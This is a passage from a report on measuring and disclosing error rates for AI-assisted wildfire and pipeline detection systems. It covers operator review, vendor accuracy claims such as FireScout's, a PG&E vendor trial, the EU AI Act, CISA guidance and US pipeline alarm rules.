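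The reference standard has to be independent of the operators' verdicts, and the company should say how many cases it checked. For example, finding three events in 300,000 windows supports an estimate of about 300 misses. If nobody searched for missed fires, the company should write "not measured", because "no known missed fires" is uninformative without a search.

### Software alone and with operators

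| Result | Software alone | Software and operators |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 152,700 | 8,565 confirmed |
| Real alerts | about 2,700 | 2,565 |
| False alerts | about 150,000 | 6,000 |
| Unresolved alerts | 0 | 0 |
| Missed events | about 300 | about 435 |
| Recall, with 95% interval | 90% (76% to 98%) | 85.5% (72% to 93%) |
| Precision, with 95% interval | 1.8% (1.7% to 1.8%) | 29.9% (29% to 31%) |
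| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| False alerts per station per day | 7 | 0.3 |

A utility that plans to use its own reviewers needs the first column, because its control room will receive those 152,700 alerts. A fire chief who receives only confirmed alerts needs the second. A company that publishes only one column hides either the work its reviewers do or the real events they reject.

Counts let readers check the percentages, calculate others and see how much evidence there is. The interval for recall is wide because the search found only three missed events, so a competitor with a recall of 85% might be just as good. Precision has a narrow interval because responders followed up thousands of alerts.

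The example has no unresolved alerts, but real data usually include some, and they can change the result. NASA's archive trial left 53 of 247 new methane alerts unresolved. Precision for the 247 alerts is 64% if the unresolved ones were all false and 85% if they were all real. Dropping them gives a single figure of 81%, which leaves out this uncertainty.

Accuracy is missing from the table on purpose, because empty windows inflate it.

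The last part of the form describes the operators:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| True alerts confirmed | 95% (95% interval 91% to 98%) |
| False alerts confirmed | 4% |
| Time from alert to verdict | 2.3 minutes on average; fewer than 1% wait over ten minutes in the queue |
| Workload | Two reviewers on duty, each judging about 106 alerts an hour and busy 88% of the time |

Without the two confirmation rates, a reader cannot tell whether the accuracy comes from the software or the review. Software with 30% precision and operators who confirm everything would also produce 30% precision after review. The time and workload lines show the conditions under which operators achieved those rates. If a customer adds cameras but no reviewers, the queue will grow and the rates may fall.

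### "99.9% accuracy"

Alchera X sells FireScout, software that looks for smoke in pictures from existing wildfire cameras. In Alchera X (2025), a press release about its Australian partner WatchTowers, the company's chief executive says combining AI with "operational expertise" gives 99.9% accuracy. The release does not define accuracy or give a denominator.

Earlier accuracy figures range from 91% to 99%. AIwire (2021) reported a claimed accuracy of 97%, and TheBigRedGuide gives 91%. A slide in AlcheraX's *Wildfire Detection AI that Never Sleeps* (2022) and a press release, Alchera X (2023), both give 99%. The only version with a clear meaning is in a company announcement in Journal of Cyber Policy's *FireScout, an AI Wildfire Detection Software Program Created by Alchera X*, which describes the 99% as the detection rate for daytime fires in internal testing, with almost 90% at night. Both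 rates are recall, but the announcement does not give the number of test fires.

The 99.9% could mean at least four things, and each would require something different in the running example:

| Possible meaning | What it would take |
|---|---|
| Share of all windows classified correctly | Less than software that never raises an alert, which scores 99.99% |
| Share of operators' verdicts that are correct | About five mistakes a day among 5,090 alerts |
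| Precision after review | One false confirmation every 12 days, from 5,000 false alerts a day |
| Recall after review | One missed event every ten days |

The first would be a poor result and the third an astonishing one. The release mentions more than 1,000 fire events but not how many FireScout detected. Even if it had detected 1,000 fires without a miss, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that recall was above about 99.7%. Showing that recall was above 99.9% would take about 3,000 fires without a miss.

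A buyer also cannot tell how much human review contributes, because there is no figure for the software alone. The 2022 slides describe one person per 150 cameras who filters out false alarms before customers receive an alert. The 2025 release describes alerts that trigger camera zooms and coordination between agencies "without manual intervention".

### Sixty alerts and 0.08%

FireScout's developer also supplied an early system in Sonoma County, California. According to *Where There's Smoke, There's AI*, a short news item, the system logged over 60 alerts in its first week with a false-positive rate of 0.08%. That rate cannot be a share of the alerts, because one false alert in 60 is 1.7%, while 0.08% is one in 1,250.

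The item credits a report by ABC7 News, whose text mentions roughly 60 alerts in a week but no false-positive rate. The source and denominator of the 0.08% figure are therefore unknown.

The number of false alerts implied by the 0.08% figure depends heavily on its denominator. Route Fifty's *AI sifts through video data to spot fires* (2021) says the county had connected 25 cameras. Over a week, 0.08% of their camera-hours would be about three false alerts, so 95% of the 60 alerts would be real. With five-minute windows, there would be about 40 false alerts, and only a third of the alerts would be real. With one-minute windows, there would be about 200 false alerts, more than the total number of alerts. The figure could also be a proportion mislabeled as a percentage, since five false alerts in 60 is about 0.08, or 8%.

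The 60 alerts may also have been counted after review, because an Alchera employee checked the software's detections before they went to the dispatch centre. A low rate would then measure the software and the employee together.

Even if the 0.08% figure was correct, it could have left out the county's main problem. Sonoma switched the system on in March 2021, during the season when vineyards burn cut vegetation, and received 18 fire alerts on the first day. Route Fifty reports that the county soon paused the system because permitted burns were overwhelming its staff. The smoke was real, so a vendor could count no false positives even when the customer found the alerts unusable. After the restart on May 1, dispatchers sent 14 responses that month to fires the AI had detected, but in the vast majority of cases a 911 call came first.

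### A utility's own test

Buyers can define their figures better than this. *EPIC 3.45 Automated Fire Detection from Wildfire Alert Cameras* (2024), by the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), reports on a test of three vendors' software on up to 160 cameras. By the last phase, PG&E wanted the software to identify 95% of daytime incidents within five minutes of smoke entering the frame, and 85% at night. PG&E thus specified the unit (incidents), the time limit and the event from which time is measured.

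It also limited redundant alerts, meaning those about fires its staff already knew of, to 10% of alerts. The project's objectives included low false-positive and false-negative rates, but none of its nine performance measures was a false-positive rate. The report lists false negatives among the unwanted alerts, although a missed fire produces no alert.

PG&E found that the software consistently identified fires, but not consistently faster than its staff's existing methods. It also found that repeated alerts created too much "noise" for analysts to prioritise. It chose none of the three vendors for full deployment. A fourth vendor, tested later, came close to the targets and exceeded some of them. The report gives no measured error rates for any of the four, although PG&E offers to share data on request.

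The report does not name the vendors either. AlcheraX (2022) announced that FireScout was taking part and that a person reviewed and validated each detection. It also mentioned two fires that FireScout had detected 16 minutes before other sources. A reader cannot turn those successes into a rate without the number of fires that FireScout detected late or missed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Point 2 of its Annex III covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Oil pipelines and railways are not on that list, though AI in rail systems can be high-risk under the Act's separate provisions for regulated products.

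The European Commission published draft guidelines on these categories in May 2026. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the guidelines interpret point 2 narrowly. A system is covered only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and the authorities have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

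Several of the draft's examples concern monitoring:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to monitor critical functions such as stability | Cybersecurity monitoring of grid networks |
| Pressure sensing in water systems | Predictive maintenance of gas pipelines where separate safety systems keep working |
| Surveillance and perimeter protection of electricity infrastructure | Patrol robots in heating plants that only detect and cannot intervene |

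A utility's smoke cameras could be classified as high-risk or not. They help protect the grid, like the surveillance system, but they only detect, like the robots. Adding an operator does not settle the classification, because the Commission says that human involvement does not rule out high-risk status, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the Commission's guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

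For systems that do qualify, four articles bear on error figures:

- **Article 13** requires the provider to give users instructions that include the accuracy they can expect, the metrics behind it and the known circumstances that could affect it.
- **Article 14** requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
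- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and a declaration of that level and its metrics in the instructions.
- **Article 26** requires the organisation using the system (the deployer) to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

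These duties would improve on an undefined "99.9%", because the provider would have to name a metric in the instructions, which go to customers and not to the public. But the provider could still choose plain accuracy, and the figure would normally describe the software's performance before the customer's operators review its alerts.

The duty on automation bias concerns awareness, which is much easier to document than careful checking. A company could train its operators on the problem without ever measuring how many false alerts they confirm. The Act requires two people to verify a result separately only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, not for infrastructure alerts. Six months of logs may be enough for a camera network but not for a pipeline, which can go years between leaks.

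None of these duties applies to infrastructure yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then remain exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs a grid monitor in November 2027 may not have to declare the monitor's accuracy for years.

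### The 2025 joint guidance

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from Australia and five other allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in the systems that run physical plant. It comes closer than the AI Act to addressing the base-rate problem. It tells owners to understand the false positives and false negatives they should expect, and "how the false positives compare to the base rate of true positives". In the running example, that comparison is 5,000 false alerts a day against 90 real ones.

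The agencies also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, training staff to check its results against other sensors, and setting performance limits below which the plant returns to non-AI systems. They do not explain how to estimate the base rate or find missed events. In their example, an imaginary system that predicts generator failures, they set targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but for errors they say only that false alarms should be "rare".

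CISA and its partners state that all of their advice is voluntary. They note that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary computer systems, so owners who want to follow the advice have little technical detail to work from.

### US pipeline control rooms

Federal control-room rules already require US pipeline companies to have a written alarm management plan, whether or not AI produces the alarms (49 CFR 195.446 for hazardous liquids and 49 CFR 192.631 for gas). At least once a month, the company must identify safety-related data points that have produced false alarms, had their alarms inhibited, dropped out of the monitoring system's regular scans, or kept manually entered values longer than the work required.

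At least once a year, the company must check its alarm settings, review the plan and examine whether the amount of activity it directs to each controller leaves enough time to analyse alarms and react. It must then correct any deficiencies and keep records for inspectors.

This is the only one of the three sets of rules that makes false alarms and operators' workload part of a regular review, but it does not define a false alarm. At Marshall, staff labelled correct leak alarms "false", and reviewers who accepted those labels in a monthly review would have treated the alarms as a nuisance to reduce.

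Pipeline companies report some missed events. When a hazardous-liquid pipeline has a reportable accident, the company must tell the regulator whether it had leak-detection software and whether information from the software helped detect the accident. Answers from many companies can be used to make a rough estimate of recall for larger spills, but not of precision, because companies don't file accident reports for false alarms.

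None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish error rates before and after operator review, search at random for missed events, or measure how often operators confirm true and false alerts. A company can therefore comply with all three without knowing *s* or *f*.

### How much reporting is worthwhile

The full form would take a lot of work. In the running example, operators spend about 1,270 hours a month reviewing alerts, and searching 300,000 windows for missed events takes another 2,500. Few companies would triple their review work to publish one figure, and the time might be better spent on the alerts. Sampling windows by score or using outside fire records would take much less work.

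Most of the other lines take little work to fill in because the alert system already records them. A company can export the number of windows, alerts, confirmations and unresolved cases, the time to each verdict, the number of reviewers on duty and the software version. Seeded test alerts or a small blind re-check can give a first estimate of the operators' confirmation rates. The company can list recall as "not measured" until it has usable evidence.

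Security is a reasonable ground for withholding some details. A list of missed events by site would show an intruder or arsonist where monitoring is weakest, and an exact alert threshold could help an attacker stay below it. CISA and its partners warn that even routine readings of pressure or flow can reveal how a plant operates. Companies can publish totals for the whole network and give the regulator the details for each site in confidence. Security is a weaker reason to leave out the denominator, because knowing it would help an attacker very little.

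Published figures can also distort vendors' behaviour. If customers compare vendors only on precision, a vendor can win by raising its alert threshold and missing more fires. Reporting recall alongside precision makes that harder, but a company that has not measured recall can still raise its threshold without anyone noticing the extra missed fires.

The main difficulty for small companies is that they have too few events to estimate accuracy precisely. A pipeline company that had two leaks and detected both has a recall of 100%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 100%. Pooling results from many companies would help if they all used the same definitions. Until then, the company can describe how each leak was discovered, how long the alarm took and how the operator responded.
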